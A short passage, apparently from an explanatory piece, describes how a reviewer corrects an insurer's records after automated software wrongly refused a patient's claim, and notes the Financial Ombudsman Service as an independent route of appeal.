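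The reviewer also has the insurer look for other customers who changed plans and correct the patient's record, so that the software does not refuse her next claim for the same reason. If the reviewer had upheld the refusal, the patient could have gone to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which is independent of the insurer. The ombudsman would have received the objection, the reply, the critique and the few pages they cite.
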